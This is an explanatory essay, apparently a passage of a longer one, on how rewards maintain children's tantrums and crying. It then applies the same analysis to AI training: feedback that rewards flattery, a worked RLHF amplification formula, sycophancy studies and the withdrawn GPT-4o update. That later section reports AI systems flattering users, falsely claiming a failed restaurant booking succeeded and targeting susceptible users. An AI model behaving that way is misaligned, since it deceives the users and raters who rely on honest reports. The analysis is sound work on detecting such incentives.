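Mia screams more when screaming gets her a break, whether the tasks are easy or hard, so reward matters. She also screams more during hard tasks than easy ones when the breaks come on a timer and screaming gains her nothing. Frustration is a likely reason, although some of the screaming could be left over from earlier rewards. Reward also adds more screams per minute when the tasks are hard (0.60) than when they are easy (0.25). Mia may find it harder to hold back when frustrated, or she may value a break from hard work more.

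Most parents and teachers cannot run such an experiment and have to judge from what they see. Except where noted in the table, the weights below are for deciding whether reward helps maintain the outbursts.

| Observation | What it supports | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The child looks round for a reaction | A learned tactic or a search for comfort | Low |
| The outburst stops when the child gets what he or she wants | A tactic that has worked, or frustration that has ended | Very low |
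| The child avoids getting hurt | Some remaining control | Low |
| The child gets hurt | Neither explanation, since reward can maintain self-injury | None |
| Anger peaks early, and crying and comfort-seeking increase | Real emotion | Moderate for emotion, none against reward |
| The child has tried to stay calm and remembers little afterwards | Loss of control | Moderate for loss of control, low against reward |
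| The child is irritable between outbursts, even during enjoyable activities | Dysregulation | Moderate for dysregulation, low against reward |
| The child is calm while being aggressive | Aggression for gain | Moderate |
| Outbursts occur with an adult who gives in, but not with one who makes the same demands and holds firm | A learned tactic | Moderate, or high if the adults swap responses and the outbursts follow |
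| Outbursts become rarer when the same rewards come on a timer | A learned tactic, whatever the child feels | High |
| Outbursts continue at the same rate whatever other people do, including when the child is alone | Distress, or a sensation that the behaviour produces | High, if the test lasts long enough for old habits to fade |

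## Withdrawing the reward and reading what happens

If a consequence maintains a behaviour, ending that consequence should make the behaviour less frequent. Most parents cannot deliver rewards on a timer the way Mia's analyst did, but they can stop giving in and see whether it does over the following days.

Ignoring a child is extinction only when attention is the reward. If Mia's teacher turned away when she screamed and let her leave the worksheet unfinished, Mia would get the break she screams for. *Using Non-Violent Discipline Tools*, a review of ways to discipline children without violence, therefore distinguishes planned ignoring, which withholds attention, from escape extinction, in which a tantrum no longer gets the child out of a demand. For Mia, extinction would mean keeping the worksheet on her desk when she screams, even if the teacher speaks to her warmly.

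### A boy who screamed at bedtime

*The elimination of tantrum behavior by extinction procedures* (Williams, 1959) describes the best-known case, a boy of 21 months who had been seriously ill for much of his life. After he recovered, he screamed at bedtime unless an adult stayed until he fell asleep, which could take two hours. His parents began to put him to bed, leave the room and not go back. On the first night he screamed for 45 minutes. On the second he did not cry at all, and Williams suggested that he may have been tired from the night before. By the tenth bedtime he smiled when his parents left.

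About a week later the boy screamed when his aunt put him to bed, and she went back and stayed until he slept. The bedtime screaming then returned, and the family had to start again. The screaming had stopped by the ninth bedtime of this second attempt, and his parents reported no more bedtime tantrums over the next two years.

The aunt's mistake makes the case more convincing. A single decline could mean that the boy was getting over his illness or growing out of a fear, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to happen twice, each time just after adults stopped coming back. Her giving in can explain why he screamed on later nights, but not why he screamed that evening, since he started before she had rewarded it. Behaviour that has died out often reappears briefly after a gap, and an unfamiliar adult at bedtime may also have upset him.

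### Why occasional rewards make a behaviour last

Extinction is often harder when parents have given in only now and then, because the child is used to refusals. These parents may expect it to be easy, because the child has had few rewards.

Suppose two families decide never to give in to screaming again. In the first, screaming used to work 95% of the time. A refusal had a 5% chance under the old rule and is certain under the new one, so a single refusal is already 20 to 1 evidence that the rule has changed. In the second, screaming used to work 25% of the time. A refusal had a 75% chance under the old rule, so it takes 11 in a row to provide evidence that strong. Even if children don't do this arithmetic, a habit that has survived many runs of refusals will probably survive another.

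How long a behaviour lasts after rewards stop also depends on how much of the reward the person has recently had. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 69 adults with disabilities. Nearly all of them earned snacks or sounds they liked by repeatedly picking up a die and putting it down. When the rewards stopped, people who had just had plenty of the reward gave up sooner than people who had had very little of it. The difference was greater if each reward had taken a lot of work to earn. Some clinicians make rewards rarer before stopping them, on the theory that often-rewarded behaviour is harder to disrupt. Lambert and colleagues concluded that this preparation may do more harm than good.

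The 2026 study increased the number of participants to 90 and tested whether people persist longer when they value the reward more. The researchers measured how much each person valued the reward by raising the amount of work required to earn it until the person stopped. This measure helped predict persistence, but even with the other known influences included, the predictions never accounted for more than 30% of the differences between people, so nobody can yet tell a parent in advance how many bad evenings to expect. Prediction at home may be harder still, because hitting and screaming are much more dangerous and emotional than picking up a die.

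### Extinction bursts

When a reward is withdrawn, the behaviour it maintained sometimes gets worse before it gets better, though less often than much parenting advice suggests. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) reported this initial worsening, called an extinction burst, in 24% of 113 sets of clinical data. The figure was 36% when extinction (withdrawing the reward) was the only treatment and 12% when clinicians combined it with something else, such as rewarding a better behaviour. The clinicians had not assigned treatments at random, so some of this difference may reflect which cases got the combined treatment.

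Bursts may be more common with serious behaviour. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, an article on criticisms of applied behaviour analysis (ABA), cites a later review of 41 people whose treatment for self-injury included extinction. Nearly half of them showed a burst, an increase in aggression, or both. Again, these reactions were much rarer when extinction was part of a larger treatment. Lambert and colleagues say that little is still known about why bursts happen.

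Part of the answer may be that withdrawing the breaks leaves more working time in which to scream. Mia screamed about 1.6 times a minute while working, but only 36 times in her 40 minutes of demand sessions, because her screams earned her breaks. If the breaks stopped and she kept screaming at the same rate, she would scream about 65 times in 40 minutes of uninterrupted work. The teacher's chart would show a burst of 80%, although Mia would be no more inclined to scream than before. An observer can check for this by calculating the rate only over the time when the child does not have the reward.

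How a parent responds to a burst matters more than how common bursts are. Suppose a girl normally screams for five minutes before her father gives in. One day he resolves to hold out, but gives in after she has screamed for 20 minutes. He has rewarded her longest and probably loudest scream so far, which is how trainers shape new behaviour. He has also taught her that screaming can work even after it has failed for a long time, so his next attempt to hold out will probably take longer. If he doubts he can hold out, he would do better to grant the request at the first whimper, or before she makes a sound, than after 20 minutes.

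### Teaching a child to ask

Extinction stops rewarding a behaviour without giving the child another way to get the reward. This can be slow for the simple learner from the shop. Its rule changes θ only after a reward, so if neither screaming nor asking ever worked, it would keep screaming at the same rate forever. Real children do give up, and so do many learning programs, which compare each reward with the average and treat an unexpected refusal as a loss. But the simple learner screams less only after polite requests are rewarded. If it starts by screaming on 95% of visits and screaming never works again, it takes about 248 visits to get down to 5% when polite requests succeed 20% of the time, and about 50 when they always succeed.

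Edward Carr and Mark Durand developed a treatment that rewards children for asking. In *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training* (1985), they reported two experiments on four children with developmental disabilities, whose problems included aggression, tantrums and self-injury. They first varied how hard the tasks were and how much attention the children got from adults. Some children behaved worse when tasks were hard, some when they got little attention, and some in both situations.

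In the second experiment, the researchers taught the children to ask for what they seemed to lack. A child who had trouble with hard tasks learned to say "I don't understand", which brought help. A child who had trouble when adults paid little attention learned to ask "Am I doing good work?", which brought praise. The researchers also taught each child a phrase that brought something irrelevant to the problem, such as praise for a child who needed help. Difficult behaviour fell sharply only with the relevant phrase.

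Both phrases gave the child practice in speaking, contact with an adult and a response, so none of these was enough to reduce the behaviour. The request had to get the child what the behaviour had been getting. Carr and Durand concluded that a request and an outburst can be "equivalent in function", so strengthening one should weaken the other. Mia would need a way to ask for a break. Teaching her to ask the teacher to look at her work would probably change little, because attention hardly affected her screaming.

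This method, called functional communication training, has been studied widely. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Communication Training for Young Children with ASD* (Blair, Park and Risse, 2025) combined 34 studies of 79 autistic children aged two to eight, who learned to ask using speech, pictures, gestures or a device that speaks for them. On a scale where 1 is normally the best possible score, the average effect was 0.97 for difficult behaviour and 0.78 for the behaviours meant to replace it. These scores measure how consistently the children did better during treatment, not how much better they did, so a consistent fall from ten screams per session to eight could score as highly as a fall to none.

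The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. Only ten of the 34 met a common American standard for this kind of research. The others fell short mainly because they took too few measurements in each phase. Seven studies checked whether the improvement lasted, and four checked whether it carried over to other situations. It is therefore well established that the method can reduce difficult behaviour while somebody is applying it, but much less certain what happens a year later.

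It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on extinction. The usual procedure rewards the request and withholds the reward after difficult behaviour, which is the extinction part. But the 21 studies that Blair and colleagues classed as using communication training alone had about the same average effect (0.93) as those that added extinction or another component (0.91). Lambert and colleagues cite research in which treatments based on reward often failed without extinction. Researchers may add extinction mainly for children who do not improve without it, which would hide its benefit in a comparison like Blair's.

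### When the behaviour comes back

Parents can't grant every request immediately, so once a child asks reliably, therapists usually make the reward less frequent or ask the child to wait. The old behaviour tends to return at this stage. Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, found that it returned in 19 of 25 cases (76%) and sometimes exceeded its average level before treatment. The child seems to remember the old tactic and use it again when asking stops working. According to *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, a flat tablet battery could be enough to bring the behaviour back, since neither asking nor screaming will then produce the tablet.

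A change of person, place or task can also bring the behaviour back. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* (Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined 749 such changes among 98 patients. Difficult behaviour returned after 25% of the changes by one criterion and 40% by another. Williams's case also involved a change of person, the aunt.

The behaviour can return even if the original explanation was right. If screaming reappears when requests stop working and fades when they work again, that is further evidence that reward affects it. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* recommends preparing families for temporary returns and continuing the treatment consistently through them. A family that takes the first bad day as proof of failure may start giving in again, turning a lapse into a lasting relapse.

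### Trials of parent training

Most of the experiments so far follow one child at a time, but randomised trials can show whether training parents helps on average. *The effectiveness of parent training for children with autism spectrum disorder* describes a meta-analysis of eight such trials, which supported parent training for disruptive behaviour. Bearss and colleagues published one of the largest trials in 2015, with 180 autistic children aged three to seven. Half the parents learned techniques for managing behaviour and half received information about autism. After 24 weeks, parents' ratings of irritability had fallen by 48% with training and 32% with information.

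The 32% is a reason for parents to be cautious about crediting a technique for an improvement. Children may improve because they get older, because a bad period has passed or because their parents feel supported. Parents who have worked hard at a technique may also rate its results generously, although in this trial clinicians who did not know which group a child was in also found more improvement after training.

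These programmes teach many things at once, so their success does not show that withdrawing rewards is what worked. Forgatch and DeGarmo (1999) came closer to testing coercion theory in a trial that randomly assigned 238 recently separated mothers of young boys to parent training or no training. Observers saw less coercive behaviour in the trained mothers, and boys tended to adjust better if their mothers' parenting had improved. Because assignment was random, the training probably caused the change in the mothers. It is less certain that better parenting helped the boys, since a boy whose behaviour improves for some other reason is also easier to parent well.

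Some treatments reduce tantrums without relying on extinction. *Reducing bedtime tantrums* (1989) randomly assigned 36 young children to graduated extinction, a routine of pleasant activities, or a control group. In graduated extinction, parents ignored the tantrum for set periods. In the routine, they moved bedtime to when the child naturally fell asleep, shared four to seven enjoyable activities beforehand, and then gradually made bedtime earlier. Both treatments reduced tantrums compared with the control group. A sleepy, content child has less reason to protest, so the routine could work even if attention had been rewarding the tantrums. It also gives parents an alternative to ignoring a screaming child.

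### Do parents teach infants to cry?

A baby's crying is the hardest test of this approach. The baby may be hungry, in pain or frightened, and cannot yet ask for help in any other way. But crying also brings an adult, whose arrival could reinforce the crying.

In the 1920s many American experts were sure that babies could learn to cry for attention. *Crying babies* (Epstein, 2012) quotes a US Children's Bureau leaflet warning mothers that picking up a crying baby would create "a household tyrant". John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, told parents to ignore crying. An experiment reported by Etzel and Gewirtz in 1967 seemed to support the experts' view. Two infants, aged six and 20 weeks, who cried a great deal, cried less when an experimenter stopped responding to their crying and rewarded eye contact and smiling instead. But the experiment included only two babies, and they may have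 cried less because the smiles they received cheered them up.

In 1972, Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth reached the opposite conclusion, that responding promptly to babies reduces their crying. They drew on attachment theory, which holds that crying evolved to bring a protective adult close, so it should stop once the adult arrives. Their evidence came from observers who visited 26 mothers and babies in Baltimore for about four hours every three weeks during the babies' first year. Babies whose mothers were slow to respond in one three-month period tended to cry more in the next. The slogan that you cannot spoil a baby by responding soon appeared in parenting magazines.

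Jacob Gewirtz and Elizabeth Boyd criticised the study in 1977. They pointed out that the longer a baby cries, the more crying there is for the mother to ignore. Crying also tends to persist from one period to the next. A baby who cries a lot at the start will therefore have a mother with a high score for unresponsiveness, and will probably still cry a lot three months later, even if her responses have no effect. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare babies who cried equally at the start.

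According to Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, in *Responsiveness to infant crying*, Ainsworth and Bell admitted in their reply that their data on ignoring cries did not strictly support a conclusion about prompt responding. When they calculated whether mothers who answered more cries had babies who later cried less often, they found no significant relation in either direction. They still expected to be proved right, but agreed that only a replication could settle the question.

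Hubbard and van IJzendoorn (1991) visited 50 Dutch mother-baby pairs 12 times each for *Maternal Unresponsiveness and Infant Crying Across the First 9 Months*, averaging almost 22 hours per pair. A wireless microphone near the baby recorded every cry, including those the mother and observer could not hear. On average, crying fell from 6.5 minutes an hour in the first three months to 3.2 in months seven to nine, but the number of cries hardly changed.

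The raw results for time spent crying were similar to Bell and Ainsworth's. Unresponsiveness in the first three months had a correlation of .53 with crying in the next three. But *Does Maternal Responsiveness Increase Infant Crying?* reports that the correlation dropped to .03 after accounting for how much each baby had cried at the start, so Gewirtz and Boyd's criticism was right. A further analysis of how much each baby's crying had changed even showed the opposite pattern, with a larger early decline among babies whose mothers were slower to respond.

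The result for the number of cries contradicted Bell and Ainsworth more directly. Mothers who ignored a larger share of cries in the first three months had babies who cried less often in the next three, after the researchers controlled for earlier crying and current unresponsiveness. The remaining correlation was −.34, so early ignoring accounted for roughly 12% of the remaining variation. The researchers found no such relation after six months. The observers had expected the opposite result, so their expectations are unlikely to have influenced the data.

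The study cannot show that this was extinction, although it looks like it, because mothers did not ignore cries at random. A mother whose baby mostly fusses mildly can safely ignore more of the fussing, and that baby might have cried less often anyway. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn acknowledge that three-month totals cannot establish whether a mother's response reinforced a particular cry.

They propose that crying includes different kinds of behaviour. Severe distress, such as pain, calls for a prompt response, while mild fussing may partly depend on its consequences. This fits an experiment by Peter Wolff in which almost all mothers hurried to a recorded pain cry but responded less anxiously to other cries. It would also explain why research on highly irritable babies from poor families suggested that babies with more responsive mothers cried less. These irritable babies may have been severely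 distressed more often. The proposal is plausible, but testing it would require varying the response to each kind of cry separately.

It can also be hard to tell which part of an adult's response matters to a baby. *Maternal unresponsiveness and infant crying* (Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, 1987) describes another of Wolff's experiments, in which caregivers changed the nappies of nine crying babies six times each, but put the wet nappy back on half the time. The babies stopped crying just as quickly with the wet nappy, which suggests that they wanted contact or handling more than a dry one. A parent who left the wet nappy on to avoid rewarding the crying, but still picked the baby up, would have withdrawn the wrong part of the response.

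### Leaving infants to cry at night

More recent studies concern infants whose parents leave them to cry so that they learn to fall asleep alone. Middlemiss and colleagues (2012) studied 25 infants, aged four to ten months, in a five-day hospital programme in New Zealand. By the third night the infants no longer cried when nurses put them to bed, but their levels of the stress hormone cortisol were about as high as on the first night. Their mothers' levels had fallen. The infants may have stopped signalling their distress without becoming less distressed.

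That is a serious possibility, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure the infants' normal cortisol levels at home. Sleeping in a strange building could have kept their levels high, or the levels may have been normal for those infants.

Gradisar and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial in Australia with 43 infants aged six to 16 months. Some parents used graduated extinction, some temporarily moved bedtime later, and some only received information about sleep. Infants in the extinction group fell asleep sooner and spent less of the night awake than those in the information group. Their cortisol did not rise, and a year later the researchers found no differences in attachment or behaviour. But with about 14 infants in each group, the trial was likely to detect only large differences.

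Bilgin and Wolke (2020) followed 178 British infants and found no link between leaving them to cry in the first six months and poorer attachment or more behaviour problems at 18 months. Parents chose whether to do this, and may have done it mainly with babies who seemed able to cope. Together, these two studies suggest that occasional use of the practice is unlikely to cause severe lasting harm in ordinary families. They do not show that the infants were comfortable at the time, or that the practice is suitable for newborns.

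### Interpreting a decline, or the lack of one

A child who cries less may have learned that crying no longer works, may be exhausted, or may have stopped signalling a need that is still there. Epstein describes an eight-month-old boy whose mother put him in a playpen and picked him up only after he had been silent for a set time. In two weeks, his crying when she first put him in fell from 25 minutes to a minute or less. The report of the case presented this as the extinction of a learned behaviour. But he still cried every time she put him down, and Epstein thinks this was probably a reaction to being separated from her. Perhaps the boy had learned to be quiet in order to be picked up, but that would not show that reward had taught him to cry.

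If a behaviour does not decline, reward may still be maintaining it. The parents may have misidentified the reward, or a grandparent may still be providing it. The parents may also have stopped withholding it too early, especially if they used to give in only occasionally. Or the child may be in distress that no change in other people's responses would relieve.

| After the reward stops | What it may mean | What would help to decide |
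|---|---|---|
| The behaviour declines over days, returns when the reward does, and declines again | The reward maintained it | Little else is needed if the pattern repeats |
| It stops after one long episode | Exhaustion | See how the next few episodes begin |
| It declines, but other signs of distress remain | The child has stopped signalling | Offer comfort when the child is quiet and look for an unmet need |
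| It rises at first, then declines | A burst, or more time without the reward | Count only the time without the reward |
| It declines with one adult but not another | The child has learned who gives in, or finds one adult more upsetting | Have the adults swap responses |
| It does not change | The wrong reward, an occasional reward from someone else, too short a test, or distress | Check what maintains it with a functional analysis |

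### The objection to ignoring distress

Some autistic people and other critics object to extinction even when it works. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* quotes one of them, Ram, who argues that extinction ignores trauma and can cause it. The article replies that Ram does not explain how extinction conflicts with research on child development. It adds that behaviour analysts define extinction as ending the link between a behaviour and its reward, and that this need not involve coldness or neglect.

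The definition is a fair answer to the charge that extinction always means ignoring a child. It answers the worry about trauma less well, because most studies of side effects count extinction bursts and aggression, and a child can suffer without showing either. Autistic people's own accounts of meltdowns are a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

One response is to withhold only the reward that maintains the behaviour. *Kind Extinction* reports on four learners whose tantrums appeared to get them out of demands or get them things they wanted. The adults stopped providing those rewards after tantrums but continued to offer comfort and attention. Tantrums declined, although the follow-up lasted only two to four weeks. This would not work for a child whose tantrums are maintained by comfort. Adults could instead give such a child plenty of comfort at other times, so that getting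 comfort no longer depends on having a tantrum.

Lambert and colleagues argue the opposite, that avoiding extinction on principle may deny people a treatment they need. This is persuasive for a child who bangs his head on a wall to escape a task, since each escape makes another injury more likely. It is much less persuasive for a baby who cries at night, or for a child who has no other way to say that a task is too hard. Showing that a reward maintains a behaviour does not show that the child should go without the reward. If Mia screams because her work is too difficult, she should probably get easier work and a way to ask for a break.

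## Finding where an AI system's training could reward manipulation

Mia's analyst had to run experiments to find out what rewarded her screaming. An AI system's developers choose its reward, so an assessor can begin by reading how they set up the training. This can reveal an incentive to manipulate before training starts, although only the trained system's behaviour can show whether it learned to act on that incentive.

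### Four questions about the feedback

An assessor can look for such incentives by asking four questions:

1. Who or what issues the reward?
2. What can they see?
3. Can the system's output change their judgement?
4. Does the system know whom it is dealing with?

An answer only has to look good to earn a good rating, so it matters what the rater can see. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an assistant that tries to book a restaurant table and fails. The user cannot see the error, so telling the user that the table is booked will probably earn a thumbs-up. The user may learn the truth only at the restaurant, long after giving the rating.

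A rater's judgement can also depend on how an answer sounds. Carroll and colleagues discuss how language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because confident language persuades raters. A program that checks a sum gives the same result however confident the answer sounds.

If a system has no information about its raters, it can only learn tactics that work on the average rater. A system that stores information about individual users can learn to use a tactic only on those who are susceptible to it, like a boy who shouts only at the parent who gives in. This also makes the tactic harder to detect, since most users never encounter it.

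Users differ in how they respond to flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions about ChatGPT. Some users tested it with deliberately bad ideas, or compared its answers with another chatbot's, and caught it flattering them. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation. The study did not measure ratings, but the same praise could plausibly earn a thumbs-down from one user and a thumbs-up from another.

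The answers to the four questions differ between the common kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Who or what issues the reward | What they see | Can the output change their judgement? | Does the system know whom it is dealing with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Annotators following guidelines | The answer, sometimes with time to check it | Yes, for example through confident language | Rarely |
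| Thumbs-up buttons | Users who choose to click | The answer, but seldom its later results | Yes, for example through flattery | Often, from the conversation or a memory feature |
| Engagement measures | A log of clicks, time spent or return visits | What users do, not whether they are glad they did it | Yes, by changing what users want | Usually, from a profile |
| Learned reward models | A model that predicts people's ratings | The text of the conversation | The model has no feelings to flatter, but it can copy the raters' weaknesses and add errors of its own | Only from what the text reveals |
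| Automatic checks | A program, such as a test of computer code | Whether the output passes | No, although the output may exploit a gap in the test | It makes no difference to the reward |

Automatic checks give an AI system the least incentive to manipulate people, but they only suit tasks whose results a program can verify. A program can't easily check, for example, whether a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce.

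### Recommender systems and long-term rewards

Before chatbots were common, researchers modelled these incentives in recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next. Carroll and colleagues explain a method that uses causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have nodes for the system's decisions, for facts about the world such as the user's interests, and for the reward. Arrows run from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control the user's interests if a path runs from its decisions, through those interests, to its reward.

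In a diagram by Evans and Kasirzadeh, the posts a user sees today change the user, which affects the reward tomorrow. A system that maximises total reward over time therefore has an incentive to make the user easier to please later.

Whether training rewards manipulation can depend on how far ahead the system optimises. Suppose an ordinary video brings one click a day, while a video that gets the user hooked on a series brings only 0.5 clicks on the first day but 1.1 on every later day. A system that maximises today's clicks will show the ordinary video. Over 30 days, the series brings 0.5 + 29 × 1.1 = 32.4 clicks and the ordinary video brings 30, so a system that maximises the month's total will choose the series. Some platforms considered longer-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, which is designed to win single clicks, but those measures can reward slower and less visible kinds of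 influence.

According to Carroll and colleagues, studies had shown by 2023 that changes to recommender algorithms can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences. Platforms had also had to demote angry posts and clickbait. This would be expected if the systems had learned to exploit such content, but publishers may also have produced more of it because it sold well. Outsiders could rarely tell which explanation was right, because platforms keep their systems private and have little reason to publish embarrassing results. There was therefore much stronger evidence that an incentive to manipulate users existed than that the systems had learned to do so.

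### How training amplifies a small preference

Even a slight bias in the reward can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its original policy, which they call the base policy. If this training worked perfectly, the trained policy would be:

π_trained(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

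Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and *r* is the answer's reward. The number β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base policy. Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, each flattering answer gets a reward of 1, every other answer gets 0, and β is 2. The flattering answers then have a weight of 0.10 × e² = 0.739, and the others keep their weight of 0.90. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.90), or about 45%.

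When β is small, a simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

change in frequency ≈ β × covariance of the behaviour with the reward

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, its covariance with reward is p(1 − p) times the behaviour's average reward advantage, where p is the behaviour's frequency. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. The expected change for the learner in the shop had the same form, with the contingency instead of the reward advantage.

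| β | Flattering answers after training | Estimate from the covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 45% | 28% |
| 4 | 86% | 46% |

The estimate falls behind because p(1 − p) grows as flattery becomes more common, at least until it reaches half of all answers.

In this idealised training, a behaviour that the base policy never produces stays at zero, whatever its reward. A rare behaviour stays rare only if training is mild. With the same reward advantage, flattery that starts at a frequency of 0.1% rises to 0.7% when β is 2 and to 75% when β is 8.

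An assessor who compares only average rewards can miss flattery that stronger training would increase. Suppose that 10% of answers are flattering again, but 90% of those get a reward of −1 and 10% get +3, while all other answers get 0. The average reward for flattery is −0.6, and mild training (β = 0.25) reduces it to about 9% of answers. Stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 82%, because the few flattering answers with a reward of +3 become much more common. An assessor should therefore also examine the answers with the highest rewards.

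The size of the reward advantage depends on how often raters choose the flattering answer. Developers commonly fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers by assuming that the probability of choosing the first is the sigmoid of its reward minus the second's. Under this assumption, an advantage of 1 means that raters choose the flattering answer 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.41, which is still enough to raise flattery from 10% to 20% when β is 2.

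### Where the bias enters

Sycophancy is the best-studied behaviour that such a bias could produce. It can earn approval in a way the user doesn't notice, but it is not always manipulation, since a model may simply repeat a user's mistake.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human judgements to see whether raters favour sycophantic answers. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic.

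| Collection | Who judged | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had made the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
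| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the common idea that people simply reward flattery. But users of the public website strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as someone's mistaken belief that they treated a friend fairly.

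That result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward is more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not hold that belief. If the conjecture is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings is riskier than training on ratings from paid raters. But the three collections also differ in their questions and answers, so comparing them cannot show whether the conjecture is right.

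Reward models show the bias more directly. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting responses a higher average score on the rest. The researchers then had a model generate several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and decreased on the others.

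Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as supportiveness. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small model with criteria that emphasised the value, and again with criteria that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the values were emphasised and 36.9% when they were suppressed, a gap that had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. But the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Well-meant criteria can therefore reward sycophancy, but how often they do so in practice is unknown.

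Giving a trained model information about the user can make it more sycophantic. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message. This is a good reason to ask whether a system has information about its user. However, the models could have learned to adapt their agreement from text in which people adapt to each other, so the result does not show that reward taught them to do it.

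### Sycophancy before any reward

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. It then usually learns to imitate example answers before developers train it on people's preferences. Some developers add a final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards that include automatic checks. If a model was already sycophantic before the preference stage, its raters' preferences cannot fully explain the sycophancy.

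*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score when it had only been trained to imitate examples was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

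The largest late rise in agreement with users' opinions, from 82% to 93%, occurred in one of the models, OLMo 3, during training on automatic checks, which flattery cannot influence. This suggests that a behaviour can increase during reward training even if the reward doesn't favour it. An assessor who saw only the final model might wrongly attribute the rise to the raters.

Other researchers give preference training a larger role. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerged during the preference stage. They attribute it to sycophancy carried over from the model that supplied the training answers. That is closer to copying a tactic than to discovering it through reward. Yang and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results, because models that had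 already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Human approval may therefore have shaped the behaviour in those earlier models.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Base models already moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely objected to a correct answer, the base models mostly kept it. All the later versions, including those that had only been trained to imitate examples, gave up correct answers more often. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in one family and increased it in another.

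Even this division is not fully settled. Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandoned correct answers in conversation, but the users in that study escalated their objections to arguments and citations, which gave the models more reason to change their answers. In any case, sycophancy in a finished chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot learned it from its raters. Stronger evidence would come from comparing versions of the same model that differ only in the reward used to train them.

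### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a problem when several things change at once. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

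The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores flattery 1 point below an honest answer, while the thumbs-up reward scores it 1.5 points above. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs-up reward has 20%, flattery scores 0.5 points lower overall. With the same rewards weighted equally, it scores 0.25 points higher. If flattery starts at 10% of answers and β is 2, it falls to about 4% with the first weights and rises to about 15% with the second.

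OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. The trial was a poor safeguard, because relying on users' approval can favour sycophancy in testing just as it can in training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model.

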